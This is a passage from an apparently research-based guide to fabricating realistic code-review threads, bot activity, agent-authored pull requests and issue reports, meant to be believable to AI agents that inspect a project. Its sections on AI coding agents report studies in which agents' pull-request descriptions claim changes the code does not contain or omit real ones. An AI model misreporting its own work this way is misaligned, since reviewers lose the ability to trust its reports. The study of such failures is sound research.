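In *Understanding Practitioners' Expectations on Clear Code Review Comments*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used earlier research and a survey of 103 practitioners to identify three requirements for a clear comment. It should be relevant to the change, meaning that a reader can interpret it without other comments. It should be informative, with a clear intention and a reason. And it should be concise, polite and about the code, not the person. Optional extras include a suggested next step and a link to further material.

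The researchers then examined 2,438 real comments, along with the code they were about. Of these comments, 28.8% failed at least one requirement. Lack of information was the most common fault (19.3%), followed by lack of relevance (11.4%) and poor expression (5.8%). One failing comment was "This change is not correct", and another was "Same here. and also all others."

The second example shows a limit of the method, because the researchers judged each comment separately and "Same here" is clear to someone who has just read the comment above it. Real threads contain many remarks that make sense only in sequence, and a generator that writes one self-contained comment at a time will not produce them.

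Lu and colleagues applied a stricter standard because they wanted comments that an automatic reviewer could usefully imitate. A comment had to be good in quality, address a defect or an improvement, state its point instead of asking, and need no outside context. Only 3% of the Tufano sample and 8% of the CodeReviewer sample qualified, and many of those dealt with typos or simple syntax errors. Chen, Li and colleagues, who also drew their comments from the CodeReviewer dataset, found 71.2% of them sufficiently clear. Similar comments can therefore seem mostly fine for one purpose and almost entirely unusable for another.

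Reviewers often write short, readable sentences but leave out the explanation. In a study by Lu and colleagues, judges gave more than half of the comments in each of two samples low marks for explaining the problem. They gave low marks for readability to only 7% of comments in one sample and 1% in the other.

A model told to write good reviews spells out what people often leave unsaid. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4 some code, three example comments and a list of the qualities of a good comment. In one test, two methods took the same two locks in different orders. GPT-4 named both methods, explained that each could end up waiting for the other, and recommended that both take the locks in the same order. Human judges ranked its comments first, ahead of those from five older tools that relied on real review comments. The judges used much the same criteria as GPT-4's instructions, so the ranking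 partly shows that it followed them.

One of the older tools responded to the same code with "Why is this needed". This sounds much more like a real reviewer, but it could be about any code. The older tools picked up the brevity of real reviewers but not their knowledge of the change, and just telling a newer model to be vague might have the same result.

In the empty-folder example, the maintainer's question about `return 0` was closer to the recommended kind of comment. A busier maintainer might have written "why 0?", or approved the change without noticing the problem. To generate "why 0?" convincingly, the builder still has to decide what the maintainer noticed in that line and whether the contributor will understand the question. A contributor who misunderstands it may fix the wrong thing, which gives a reason for the second revision and another comment from the maintainer.

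## How much of the discussion is written by bots and AI agents?

Some of the accounts in a real thread are bots, which post automatically. Projects used bots for routine chores long before language models could write readable comments. Since 2025, AI agents have also been opening and reviewing pull requests.

### Bots that post from a template

Most of the older bots do one of the five jobs below. The messages are invented but typical.

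| Job | When the bot acts | Typical message |
|---|---|---|
| Updating dependencies, the outside packages a project uses | On a schedule | A pull request titled "Bump tabulate from 0.8.9 to 0.8.10", with release notes and a list of commits |
| Reporting tests and coverage (the share of the code that the tests run) | After each push | "Coverage decreased by 0.3% to 87.1%", with a table of files |
| Checking contributor agreements, which settle the legal rights to contributed code | On a newcomer's first pull request | "Please sign the agreement before we can merge this", with a link |
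| Labelling | Seconds after a thread opens | Often no text, just a label event |
| Closing inactive threads | After a fixed number of quiet days | "No activity for 60 days. This will close in 7 days unless someone comments." |

Dependency updaters are very common. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) counted 475,379 commits by one of them, Dependabot, in 44,731 projects up to autumn 2025. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) reviews literature reporting that projects accept fewer pull requests from bots than from people, that they respond to the bots' requests more slowly, and that developers often complain about the notifications. A fabricated tracker can therefore include a few version-bump pull requests that nobody answered.

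It is harder to say what share of accounts or comments come from bots. In *A ground-truth dataset and classification model for detecting bots*, Golzadeh, Decan and colleagues (2020) labelled 5,000 GitHub accounts by hand, based on their issue and pull-request comments, and identified 527 (10.5%) as bots. They built the dataset to train a detector, so the percentage is only a rough guide to GitHub as a whole. A follow-up, *Identifying bot activity in GitHub pull request and issue comments* (2021), classified individual comments. It used 9,641 comments each from bots and people, so it can't show how common bot comments are.

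Golzadeh and colleagues' detector relies mainly on repetition. It groups an account's comments into patterns of similar text and counts the patterns. In 300 comments, a code coverage bot may have two patterns, while a person has many more. A language model that generates a whole thread will probably lose this repetition by rewording the bot's message each time. A short script that fills in a fixed template is more realistic and takes less compute.

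Bots also affect how much people say. *Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development* (Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues, 2023) summarises work by Wessel and colleagues, who found that pull requests received fewer comments after projects adopted code review bots. So a builder who adds a bot to a finished thread may need to remove some human comments, such as a maintainer's reminder to run the tests.

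### The Stale bot

GitHub introduced the Stale bot in 2017. The bot labels a thread as stale and posts a warning after a set period without activity, then closes the thread if nothing happens for a second period. Wessel and colleagues found that most of the 765 projects they examined used it for both issues and pull requests, and rarely changed the settings afterwards.

Critics have called the bot "harmful" and a "false economy", arguing that closing unresolved threads produces duplicates, scatters information and frustrates people. Its creators reply that hundreds of projects have found it helps maintainers focus on the most important work. Projects do struggle with backlogs. In June 2016 DefinitelyTyped, a large open-source project, declared "bankruptcy" and closed every unresolved pull request from before May.

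Khatoonabadi and colleagues tested some of these claims on pull requests. They took the 20 projects with the most pull requests among those that had at least a year of history before adopting the bot and had then used it for at least 12 months in a row. Home Assistant, Grafana and Homebrew were among them. For each project they compared the year before adoption with the year after, using an interrupted time series. This method fits the trend before an event, extends it as if the event had never happened, and compares the result with the fitted trend afterwards:

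*Y<sub>t</sub>* = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × *time* + β<sub>2</sub> × *adoption* + β<sub>3</sub> × *time since adoption* + controls

*Y<sub>t</sub>* is a monthly measure such as the number of merged pull requests. β<sub>1</sub> is the trend before adoption, β<sub>2</sub> is any jump at adoption, and β<sub>3</sub> is the change in the trend afterwards. The controls are the project's age and its numbers of pull requests, contributors and maintainers at adoption.

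Compared with the extended trend, the researchers found these changes:

- Projects closed 15% more pull requests without merging them in the first month, but 10% fewer by the end of the first year.
- They merged 24% fewer by the end of the year.
- Merged pull requests got their first review 21% sooner.
- In the twelfth month, pull requests that ended unmerged reached that end 22% sooner.
- The number of active contributors each month was 14% lower.
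- The number of comments did not change significantly.

The results give both sides some support. The bot cleared old pull requests, and maintainers responded faster to the ones they later merged. But the number of contributors fell, as the critics would expect, and this may explain part of the fall in merges. The study doesn't cover issues or test the critics' claims about duplicates and scattered information.

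The evidence that the bot caused these changes is also limited, because there was no comparison group of projects without it. One project had changed its automated testing less than a month before adopting the bot, though the researchers consider it unlikely that most of the 20 projects made a similar change around the time of adoption. The study included only projects that had used the bot for a full year, so it left out any whose maintainers disliked the bot enough to remove it sooner.

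Projects configured the bot very differently. In Solana, it warned after 15 days of inactivity, closed the pull request after 7 more, and acted on 71% of open pull requests in an average month. In nixpkgs, which had a backlog of 2,054 at adoption, the bot waited 180 days and never closed anything. Projects with larger backlogs did not use it more aggressively. A builder can therefore choose almost any settings, but the dates in every thread have to fit them. If the bot waits 60 days, it can't post a warning on day 43. If the project adopts the bot partway through the history, the bot should warn about many old threads at once.

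In 14 of the 20 projects, the pull requests that the bot acted on had more comments than other pull requests and gained more commits after submission. In 19, participants took longer to respond. In all 20, their authors had submitted fewer pull requests before. A realistic example would be a newcomer who makes the requested changes, waits two months for the maintainer to look again, and gets a reply from the bot.

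### Agents that open pull requests

An agent-authored pull request is one in which an AI coding agent wrote the code and usually the description. AIDev, the main collection of these pull requests, comes from *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, in which Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) searched GitHub for the marks that five agents leave. Branch names start with "codex/" for OpenAI's Codex, "copilot/" for GitHub's Copilot and "cursor/" for Cursor. Devin posts from its own bot account, and Anthropic's Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author.

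By 22 June 2025 the search had found 456,535 pull requests. The 2026 release, which runs to 1 August 2025, contains about twice as many. Most are in little-known repositories, and only 7,122 of those in the first release came from repositories with more than 500 stars.

Pull requests also show only part of what agents do. Khosravani and Mockus searched commits for traces of agents and found an almost entirely different set. Codex, which dominates the pull requests, hardly appears in commits. Claude Code has few pull requests, but they found 850,157 of its commits up to autumn 2025. A search for its account name alone would have caught 3.3% of them. Farrag (2026) points out in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that many agent-authored pull requests also appear under the account of a developer who often works in the repository.

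*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an estimate by Robbes and colleagues that between 22% and 29% of more than 120,000 repositories had adopted coding agents by February 2026. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that a small subset of projects accounts for the intensive use, and that projects with one to five contributors use agents more than larger ones do. *Agentic Very Much!* (2026) found agents to be "already ubiquitous" in its sample of newly created projects. An established project with no visible agents is therefore still believable in 2026, but a project started in 2026 without them would be unusual.

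Li and colleagues compared the outcomes of pull requests by agents and by people in the repositories with more than 500 stars. The remaining pull requests in each row were still open.

| Author | Merged | Closed unmerged | Median hours to merge | Median hours to close unmerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.8% | 16.1% | 3.9 | 27.6 |
| Codex | 65.3% | 21.3% | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 32.7% | 6.9 | 1.8 |
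| Cursor | 51.4% | 21.5% | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Devin | 48.9% | 48.4% | 2.2 | 93.9 |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 32.1% | 17.2 | 4.6 |

The rows for Claude Code and Cursor cover fewer than 150 pull requests each. The rates also depend heavily on which pull requests researchers count. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) uses a later version of AIDev and reports rates of 68.0% for Copilot and 61.6% for Devin. The paper excludes pull requests that are still open or have no comments from anyone but the creator. All of these figures describe agents from mid-2025, and current ones may do better.

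Agents also did well at some kinds of work. People merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes and 76.5% of those by human authors.

### Why maintainers turn them down

Many rejected pull requests have no explanation for the rejection in their threads. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) examined 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from people, and found that 67.9% had no explicit reviewer feedback. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) could not determine the reason for about a third of the rejections it examined. This figure is probably lower because the study first excluded every pull request without a human comment.

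When researchers could find a reason for a rejection, it was often unrelated to the quality of the code. Farrag summarises a study by Ehsani and colleagues in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which analysed 600 rejections, also mentions unwanted features, changes submitted to the wrong branch and breaches of contribution policies.

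Some pull requests close for reasons specific to agents. Reviewers sometimes reject a change because they distrust AI-generated code, and Devin withdraws its own pull requests after they have been inactive for a while. These withdrawals may explain why Devin's unmerged pull requests take a median of almost four days to close, compared with five hours or less for the other agents.

Agents have also changed how some issues are written. A maintainer can assign an issue to Copilot, which reads the whole discussion up to that point and opens a pull request. For *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?*, Sayagh (2025) collected 3,180 pull requests that began this way and had a language model score the issues on 32 criteria. Maintainers merged the pull request more often when the issue was short and well scoped and gave guidance on the relevant files and the implementation. An issue that reads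 like a work order would look odd from a user in 2019, but in 2026 it may be a maintainer's instructions to Copilot. Most agent-authored pull requests don't start from such an issue, though. AIDev's subset of 33,596 pull requests from repositories with over 100 stars records only 4,923 links to issues.

### AI reviewers

In the popular repositories that Li and colleagues studied, bots reviewed 20.1% of agent-authored pull requests and 10.0% of human-authored ones, sometimes alongside a human reviewer. Nine of the ten most active review bots used AI, and the tenth, GitHub's security scanner, applies fixed rules. The review bot often came from the same company as the agent that wrote the code. For example, Copilot's reviewer supplied 91% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests. CodeRabbit, an independent product, reviewed code by both people and agents.

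Fatima and Bangash (2026), in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, analysed 7,416 comments by reviewer bots. The comments were civil and prescriptive, and mostly concerned bug fixes, testing and documentation. The more comments a bot posted on a pull request, the lower their average quality. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 300 projects, developers adopted only 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, a significantly lower share than for human reviewers. A fabricated AI reviewer should therefore write wordy, polite comments, and developers should ignore most of its suggestions.

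Chowdhury and Ferdous (2026) found in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* that maintainers merged 45% of pull requests with only AI reviewers, compared with 68% of those with only human reviewers. This doesn't show that AI reviews cause rejection, because people may not bother to review a change they don't intend to merge.

There is less agreement about how much people still review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source repositories for AI research and development. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of those without AI involvement, a share that has held steady since early 2024. The rate for pull requests involving AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, though weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap. Among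 "fleet operators", a term that suggests people who run many agents at once, the review rate was below 30%.

Li and colleagues, however, found no formal review on 75% of human pull requests. The choice of projects probably explains much of the difference, but Li and colleagues also included pull requests that nobody merged. A builder has to decide whether the invented project requires reviews before deciding how many to generate.

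There is also little evidence from companies on this question. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, by Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), cites one enterprise where AI tools roughly doubled pull requests per engineer. Automated review overtook human review there, and the load on each remaining human reviewer also roughly doubled.

### Dating a history by its participants

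An agent that inspects a fabricated project can check whether each participant existed at the time. These are approximate earliest dates:

| Participant or trace | Earliest date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Dependabot | 2017 | Khosravani and Mockus |
| Stale bot | 2017 | Khatoonabadi and colleagues |
| Devin's bot account | December 2024 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude named as co-author | February 2025 | Li and colleagues |
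| Codex branches | May 2025 | Li and colleagues |
| Copilot as author of a pull request | May 2025 | *Comparing AI Coding Agents* |

A few traces are older, such as the commits by Copilot's agent that Khosravani and Mockus list from November 2024. But whoever makes a commit can set its date, so the later date is safer for a builder to use. Their December 2024 snapshot contained no CLAUDE.md files. By April 2026, 21,078 projects had such a file or a related settings folder.

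GitHub's rules also change over time. According to *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026), GitHub announced new settings for access to pull requests in February 2026, and in June it announced a limit on how many pull requests a user without write access can have open. If a project turned on a limit below ten that summer, a user without write access could not have ten pull requests open there in August.

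The same crash on an empty folder would produce different discussions in 2019 and 2026. In 2019, a contributor writes the two-line fix, a coverage bot posts a percentage, and the maintainer asks "why 0?". In 2026, the maintainer might assign the issue to Copilot, which opens a pull request from a "copilot/" branch, with a tidy description under several headings. Copilot's reviewer then leaves two courteous suggestions, which the maintainer ignores before merging.

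Whether a fluent paragraph looks realistic therefore depends on when it was written and who posted it. In a 2019 thread, long, faultless explanations from every participant would look generated. In a 2026 thread, readers expect them from Copilot or CodeRabbit, and an AI reviewer that wrote "why 0?" would look odd. Human accounts are harder to judge because developers now post agents' work under their own names. One polished description from a maintainer proves nothing, but readers have more reason for suspicion if the maintainer's offhand replies are just as polished.

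Setting the project in 2019 does not entirely avoid these problems. If an agent is supposed to be working in it now, the history has to continue to the present, or the project will look abandoned. A project that began in 2019 and is still active might have Dependabot from the start, the Stale bot from 2020 and its first agent-authored pull request in late 2025. Adding agents is also risky, since Mythos 5 treated a CLAUDE.md file in a real repository as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. Leaving agents out also means fewer accounts and dates to keep consistent.

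## How does discussion refer to code, and where does generated text go wrong?

A comment about code is true or false of a particular version of that code, regardless of who posts it. The comment "why 0?" makes sense only if the line it refers to contains a 0. A person skimming the thread will rarely check this, but an agent with a copy of the repository can do so in seconds.

### What a comment can point at

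These are the main ways in which a thread refers to code. The examples come from the invented tool that prints average file sizes.

| Reference | Example | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Closing keyword | "Fixes #41" | Issue 41 describes this problem and closes at the merge |
| Commit hash | "Broken since 3f2a9c1" | That commit is older than the comment and changed the relevant code |
| File and line | "`sizes.py`, line 9" | The line exists in that revision and does what the comment says |
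| Name in the code | "`average_size` can return None" | The function has that name in that revision and behaves that way |
| Error trace | "ZeroDivisionError", with a file and line | The reporter's version divides on that line |
| Test result | "13 passed" | That revision has 13 tests and passes them all |
| Version number | "Still happens in 1.4.2" | Version 1.4.2 was already out and had the bug |

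An error trace is the list of function calls and line numbers that a program prints when it crashes. It describes the version the reporter had installed, which may be months older than the current code. If a fabricated reporter uses version 1.3, the line numbers have to come from that version. If a generator takes them from the latest code, they may be off by a few lines.

People type some references, and the platform creates others. *PR-SZZ* (Bludau and Pretschner, 2022), a study of how to trace bugs to their fixes, describes both kinds. GitHub turns "#41" into a link, and when a pull request mentions an issue, GitHub also records the mention in the issue. A fabricated mention therefore needs an entry in both threads. Jira puts links in a separate section, and developers write the project's name with the issue number, as in KAFKA-9176.

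Merging can break references to commits. Some projects squash a pull request, combining its commits into one new commit. Others rebase it, recreating the commits on top of the latest code. In both cases the main history gets new hashes, so a hash quoted during the review may not match anything there. This is normal, but it limits what an agent can check. An agent that has only the main branch of a project that squashes can't see the first revision of any pull request.

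### How many fixes have no link

An issue-commit link is a recorded connection between an issue and the commit or pull request that addresses it. A generator that starts from a list of fixes can easily link every fix to an issue, but in real projects some of these links are missing.

In *Fair and Balanced?* (2009), Bird, Bachmann and colleagues searched commit messages for bug numbers. They accepted a match if the bug existed in the tracker and someone had worked on fixing it within seven days of the commit. To check the method, they read 1,500 messages it had marked as unlinked and found only six missed links. For AspectJ, they used an existing dataset. The shares below are calculated from their counts.

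| Project | Fixed bugs | Share linked to a commit |
|---|---|---|
| NetBeans | 68,299 | 55% |
| Apache web server | 1,383 | 50% |
| Gnome | 117,021 | 39% |
| Eclipse | 113,877 | 31% |
| AspectJ | 1,121 | 31% |
| OpenOffice | 33,924 | 8% |

Links were missing more often for severe bugs. In Apache, 63% of fixed minor bugs had a link, compared with 15% of "blocker" bugs, the most severe kind. Gnome and Eclipse showed the same trend, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps people in a hurry to fix a serious bug don't add the link. Experienced people linked more often. In Eclipse, the median person who closed a linked bug had closed 457 others before, compared with 188 for all fixed bugs.

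A search for bug numbers can't find a fix whose author never mentioned the bug. For *The Missing Links* (2010), a core developer of the Apache web server reviewed all 493 commits from a six-week period and identified the ones that fixed bugs. The paper reports "serious and consequential problems in the data".

Later studies also found many missing links between issues and commits. *Automated Recovery of Issue-Commit Links Leveraging Both Textual and Non-textual Data* (2021) cites a count by Ruan and colleagues in which 42.2% of issues had a link to a commit. *Traceability in the Wild* (2018) found that about 48% of commits across six projects had no link to an issue, ranging from 15% in Derby, a database, to 76% in Maven, a build tool. Even in Derby, 1,272 of the 2,638 bug issues had no linked commit, and another 273 had more than one. A fabricated tracker therefore also needs bugs that took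 two or three attempts to fix. *LinkRank* (2026) notes that most software for recovering missing links doesn't model issues with more than one commit, because it judges each pair of issue and commit separately.

All of these studies except *PR-SZZ* mainly concern links between issues and commits, while on GitHub people often link an issue to a pull request. Bludau and Pretschner compared the two kinds of link on six projects from 2015 to 2021. For bugs tracked on GitHub, searching commit messages found a fix for only 14%, and adding pull requests raised this to 49%. For bugs tracked in Jira, the best search of commit messages found a fix for 56%, and adding pull requests raised this to 61%. A builder imitating GitHub should therefore put most links in pull requests, and one imitating Jira should put issue numbers in commit messages. In 467 cases the pull request was older than the report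 of the bug it fixed. For 36% of all the bugs, no method found a fix, though some of these bugs probably never needed a code change.

Companies may link bugs to code changes more consistently. For *The Secret Life of Bugs*, Aranda and Venolia (2009) surveyed 110 Microsoft employees about the last bug they had helped to resolve. In 23% of the cases where the fix changed code, the bug's record had no link to the change. In *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets*, Nguyen, Adams and Hassan (2010) found biases even in the nearly complete records of a commercial project with strict rules. A fully linked tracker is therefore possible, but the builder should have a reason for it, such as a check that blocks any commit without an issue number.

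### One pull request, two revisions, five comments

After pull request 43, the invented tool no longer crashes on an empty folder. The function `average_size` returns `None`, and the tool prints "Average: None bytes". A contributor notices this and opens pull request 52 without filing an issue first. This is the first revision:

```
     average = average_size(folder)
-    print(f"Average: {average} bytes")
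+    if not average:
+        print("No files found")
+    else:
+        print(f"Average: {average} bytes")
```

The second revision replaces `if not average:` with `if average is None:`. It also adds a test, `test_empty_files`, which runs the tool on a folder that contains only empty files. The thread has five comments:

| Comment | Posted on | Why it is true there |
|---|---|---|
| Test bot: "12 passed" | Revision 1 | The project has 12 tests, and none uses a folder of empty files |
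| Reviewer: "0 counts as false, so a folder of empty files prints 'No files found'" | Revision 1 | Python does treat 0 as false in a condition |
| Contributor: "Tried it with two empty files and you're right" | Revision 1 | Anyone who runs this revision sees that message |
| Test bot: "13 passed" | Revision 2 | The revision adds one test and passes it |
| Reviewer: "`is None` works. The message could name the folder, but that can wait" | Revision 2 | The check is correct, and the message doesn't name the folder |

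Three of these comments do not match the code that the maintainer merged, which has 13 tests and no longer prints "No files found" for a folder of empty files. The thread is still correct, because each comment was true when its author posted it. A checker that compared every comment with the final code would wrongly reject the thread.

Now suppose the builder regenerates the code and the first revision already contains `if average is None:`, so the second only adds the test. The bot's two reports and the approval remain true, but the reviewer now complains about a bug that doesn't exist. The complaint alone might pass as a misreading, but a misreading can't explain the contributor's reply, which describes running the code and seeing a message that the new code would not have printed.

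A change in another file can also make a review comment false. Suppose that `average_size` still returns 0 for an empty folder, as it did in the first revision of pull request 43, and that no existing test covers this. The diff of pull request 52 stays the same, the complaint and the reply are still true, and the tests still pass. But `average` is now never `None`, so the reviewer's "`is None` works" is false, and the approved version prints "Average: 0 bytes" for an empty folder.

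### Five kinds of error

The same pull request can illustrate the errors that a generator is likely to make.

A generated comment may cite something that doesn't exist yet. For example, a reviewer of the first revision might ask why `test_empty_files` ignores subfolders, when that test is only added in a later revision. A script can catch most of these errors by searching the revision under review for every file and function that a comment mentions. It will also flag some valid comments, because people propose names for things that nobody has written yet.

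A generated comment may claim a change that no revision makes, for example "Done, the message names the folder now". The error is the false claim, since it is normal for some review requests to go unaddressed.

Generated discussion may quote test results or program output that the code could not have produced. For example, a contributor might report that the tool now prints "Average: 0 bytes" for a folder of two empty files, when it prints "Average: 0.0 bytes" because Python's division gives 0.0. A model can easily make this mistake if it writes the output without running the code. The builder can avoid this by running each revision and pasting in what it prints.

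A reviewer may also know the final fix too early, even if every comment is accurate. An experienced Python programmer could well suggest `is None` on seeing the first revision. But if the comment also proposes a test called `test_empty_files`, and the contributor then adds a test with exactly that name, the name probably came from the finished code. A model given the whole diff before it writes the early comments is likely to make this mistake. The same fault in an issue is called solution leakage.

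Finally, a generator may resolve every point in a thread. In the example, nobody acts on the reviewer's suggestion about naming the folder, but a generator might add a third revision to address it, followed by thanks. One such thread doesn't prove that the text was generated, since some real reviews are that orderly. An agent would have to read 20 threads from the project to notice that no point is ever dropped.

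### How often descriptions misstate the code

Researchers have measured a related problem in real projects, where agents describe their own changes. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents, all from the AIDev collection. They gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

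*s* = 0.3 × *s*<sub>scope</sub> + 0.4 × *s*<sub>files</sub> + 0.3 × *s*<sub>task</sub>

The scope part measures how well the description's length suits the size of the change. The files part covers whether the change includes the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests. The task part compares the wording with the type of task, such as a bug fix. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand and used these to choose a cut-off of 0.61, below which they counted a description as a serious mismatch.

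They found 406 serious mismatches, or 1.7%. The rate was 8.7% for Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor and under 1% for Claude Code, Codex and Devin. These figures are probably too low. In the hand-labelled sample, the score detected only 55% of the true mismatches, and 26% of those it flagged were false alarms. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true share would be about 2.4%, but this is only a rough correction because the sample was not a simple random one. The score also doesn't account for what the code does, so a description that says a function returns 0 when it returns `None` could get full marks.

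To find out what goes wrong, the researchers classified 432 descriptions by hand, this time including partial mismatches. They identified eight types, of which three made up most cases:

- The description claims changes that the code doesn't contain (45.4%).
- It leaves out significant changes (22.0%).
- It is a placeholder or generic text (18.8%).

In 74% of Copilot's mismatches, the description claimed changes that were missing from the diff. Some of these pull requests may simply have been unfinished, since the researchers advise reviewers to check first that the diff isn't empty. An abandoned pull request with an ambitious description and no code would therefore be realistic in a tracker set in 2025.

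Maintainers merged 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches and 80.0% of the others. Copilot accounts for much of this gap, because it wrote more than half of the mismatched pull requests and maintainers merged only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, the rates calculated from the paper's figures are about 62% and 82%. The difference remained significant after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But they did not show that the descriptions caused the rejections, and poor work might explain both the mismatches and the rejections.

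Two studies compared how accurately people and agents describe their changes, with mixed results. In *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) used 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. They measured how similar each description was to its diff, both in shared words and in embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's meaning. Agents scored slightly higher on every measure. On one of the embedding measures, agents averaged 0.936 and people 0.929.

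Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared samples of 647 agent-authored and 571 human-authored pull requests. They measured how similar each commit message was to one that a separate model generated from the diff, and agents had a higher median score than people (0.72 compared with 0.68). People's pull-request descriptions were slightly more similar to their commit messages than agents' were (0.88 compared with 0.86). This second score doesn't compare the description with the code, so an agent that makes the same false claim in the description and the commit messages would score well.

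Neither study measured whether descriptions were true. "The function returns None" and "the function never returns None" contradict each other but share nearly all their words. Even the least similar human description in Ogenrwot and Businge's data scored 0.63 on the measure mentioned above, which leaves little room to separate good descriptions from bad ones. Ogenrwot and Businge also left out unmerged pull requests, which account for most of the serious mismatches that Gong and colleagues found. When Gong and colleagues tried an embedding model as a detector, it flagged 60% of all pull requests, and only about 8% of its flags in the hand-labelled sample were correct.

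Research on missing links between issues and commits faces the same difficulty. *Back to the Basics* (2025) gives the example of an issue that asks to upgrade the nb-javac component to version 11. The commit with the most similar wording also mentions nb-javac several times, but it updates files for version 12 of the Java development kit. The real fix shares fewer words with the issue. *Think Harder and Don't Overlook Your Options* (2026) also warns that an issue and a commit can be similar in meaning but unrelated. A builder who accepts generated comments because they resemble the diff will therefore accept many false ones.

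Comments on someone else's code may be harder to get right than descriptions of one's own. Pham and Ghaleb cite earlier work that found hallucinations (invented or incorrect statements) in 50% of generated code reviews and 20% of generated commit messages. Those rates depend on the models and the information they were given, but both are far above 1.7%, perhaps because a score based on length and file types misses most small falsehoods.

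### Human slips and generated contradictions

People misstate code too, so a tracker with no errors would be unusual. Aranda and Venolia reconstructed the histories of ten bugs at Microsoft from the bugs' records and interviews with 26 people. Seven of the records were wrong or misleading, and all ten were incomplete. One person had resolved a bug before its record existed. Two records stayed open long after the fix because the people responsible forgot to close them. In another case, a developer fixed a bug without knowing that a tester had already reported it.

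Their survey suggests how common some of these faults are. Respondents said the record of how their last bug was resolved was inaccurate in 10% of cases. The steps to reproduce the bug were missing, incomplete or inaccurate in 18% of cases, the cause in 26% and the account of the fix in 35%. The bug's official owner drove the work in only 34% of cases and had nothing to do with it in 11%.

A label such as "bug fix" can also be a poor summary of a commit. *Large-Scale Manual Validation of Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) estimates that only 17% to 32% of the changes in such commits modify the source code to fix the problem. The rest presumably includes tests, documentation and tidying up. A fabricated commit that only fixes a bug may therefore be neater than a typical real one.

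None of these studies counted how often human reviewers make false claims about the code they are discussing, so a builder has no measured rate to aim for and has to judge each error by whether a person could have made it.

A human slip has a cause that the builder can name, such as something the person had seen or forgotten. A contributor writes in the description that the function returns 0, changes it to `None` during the review and forgets to update the description. A reviewer complains about a line that has since gone because they have an old copy of the code open. Someone types #14 instead of #41. A sentence is a contradiction if no version of the project and no ordinary mistake would have led the person to write it. For example, a contributor might report running the code and seeing a message that no revision could print, which is a contradiction unless the builder decides that the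 contributor is lying.

Whether an error is plausible also depends on who or what produced the reference. A person can type the wrong line number or say that all the tests pass after running only half of them. But GitHub does not attach a review comment to a line that isn't in the file, and if a bot reports 13 tests when the revision has 12, there has to be a technical explanation, such as a leftover file from an earlier run. Builders should therefore keep deliberate errors to the text that people type and let software fill in the rest.

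The responses to a wrong claim can also help show whether a thread was generated. In a real thread, someone may correct the claim in the next comment or everyone may ignore it, but the code behaves as it did before. In a generated thread, other participants may accept the claim and build on it, which starts a consistent hallucination, an invented fact that later texts repeat. For example, one colleague might believe a reviewer who wrongly says that `average_size` skips hidden files. But if three colleagues plan a feature around that claim, and their code works as though it were true, they can't have been working on this program.

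## How is an issue report generated from a code change?

A model that describes a program without running it can include output that no version of the program would print. Researchers largely avoid this in the opening post of a bug report by running the program first and giving the model the output.

Researchers generate issue reports from code changes to make training tasks for coding agents. Each task needs a description of the problem, and too few code changes have a real issue that provides one. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) started from 29.5 million GitHub pull requests. About 8.6 million included tests, but fewer than one in ten of those also had a linked issue. The rest have code and tests but no issue report, so a model has to write one.

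### From the change to the report

The invented file-size tool can show the steps. After pull request 52, it prints "No files found" for an empty folder and "Average: 0.0 bytes" for a folder of empty files, and all 13 of its tests pass.

1. A person or a program makes a change that breaks something. Here it replaces `if average is None:` with `if not average:`.
2. A script runs the tests on both versions. Twelve tests pass on both, but `test_empty_files` fails on the broken one. Researchers call this a fail-to-pass test, because it fails with the bug and passes without it.
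3. The script gives a language model the diff, the code of the failing test and the output. The output shows that the test expected "Average: 0.0 bytes" and got "No files found".
4. The model writes an issue from the point of view of a user who has seen only the symptom.

The resulting report might read, "I ran this on a folder with two empty log files and it said there were no files. Shouldn't the average be 0?" This accurately describes how the broken version behaves, without mentioning the condition that causes the problem.

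*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to 128 Python projects. To create bugs, the researchers had a model rewrite functions, altered code mechanically (by inverting a condition, for example), combined the resulting bugs, and undid old pull requests. Of about 100,000 candidate changes, they kept the half that broke at least one test. Writing each issue cost about 2.5 cents.

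A pipeline can also start from a real fix and treat the code before it as the broken version. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, did this with commits and found that models given only the diff often wrote generic descriptions that missed the point of the change. Human reporters often include failing tests and error traces, so the researchers gave the model those as well. *SWE-Hub* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which the model infers the expected behaviour from the test and the actual behaviour from the logs.

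Because the reports rely on tests, they can't cover problems that no test detects, such as a misaligned column or a confusing message.

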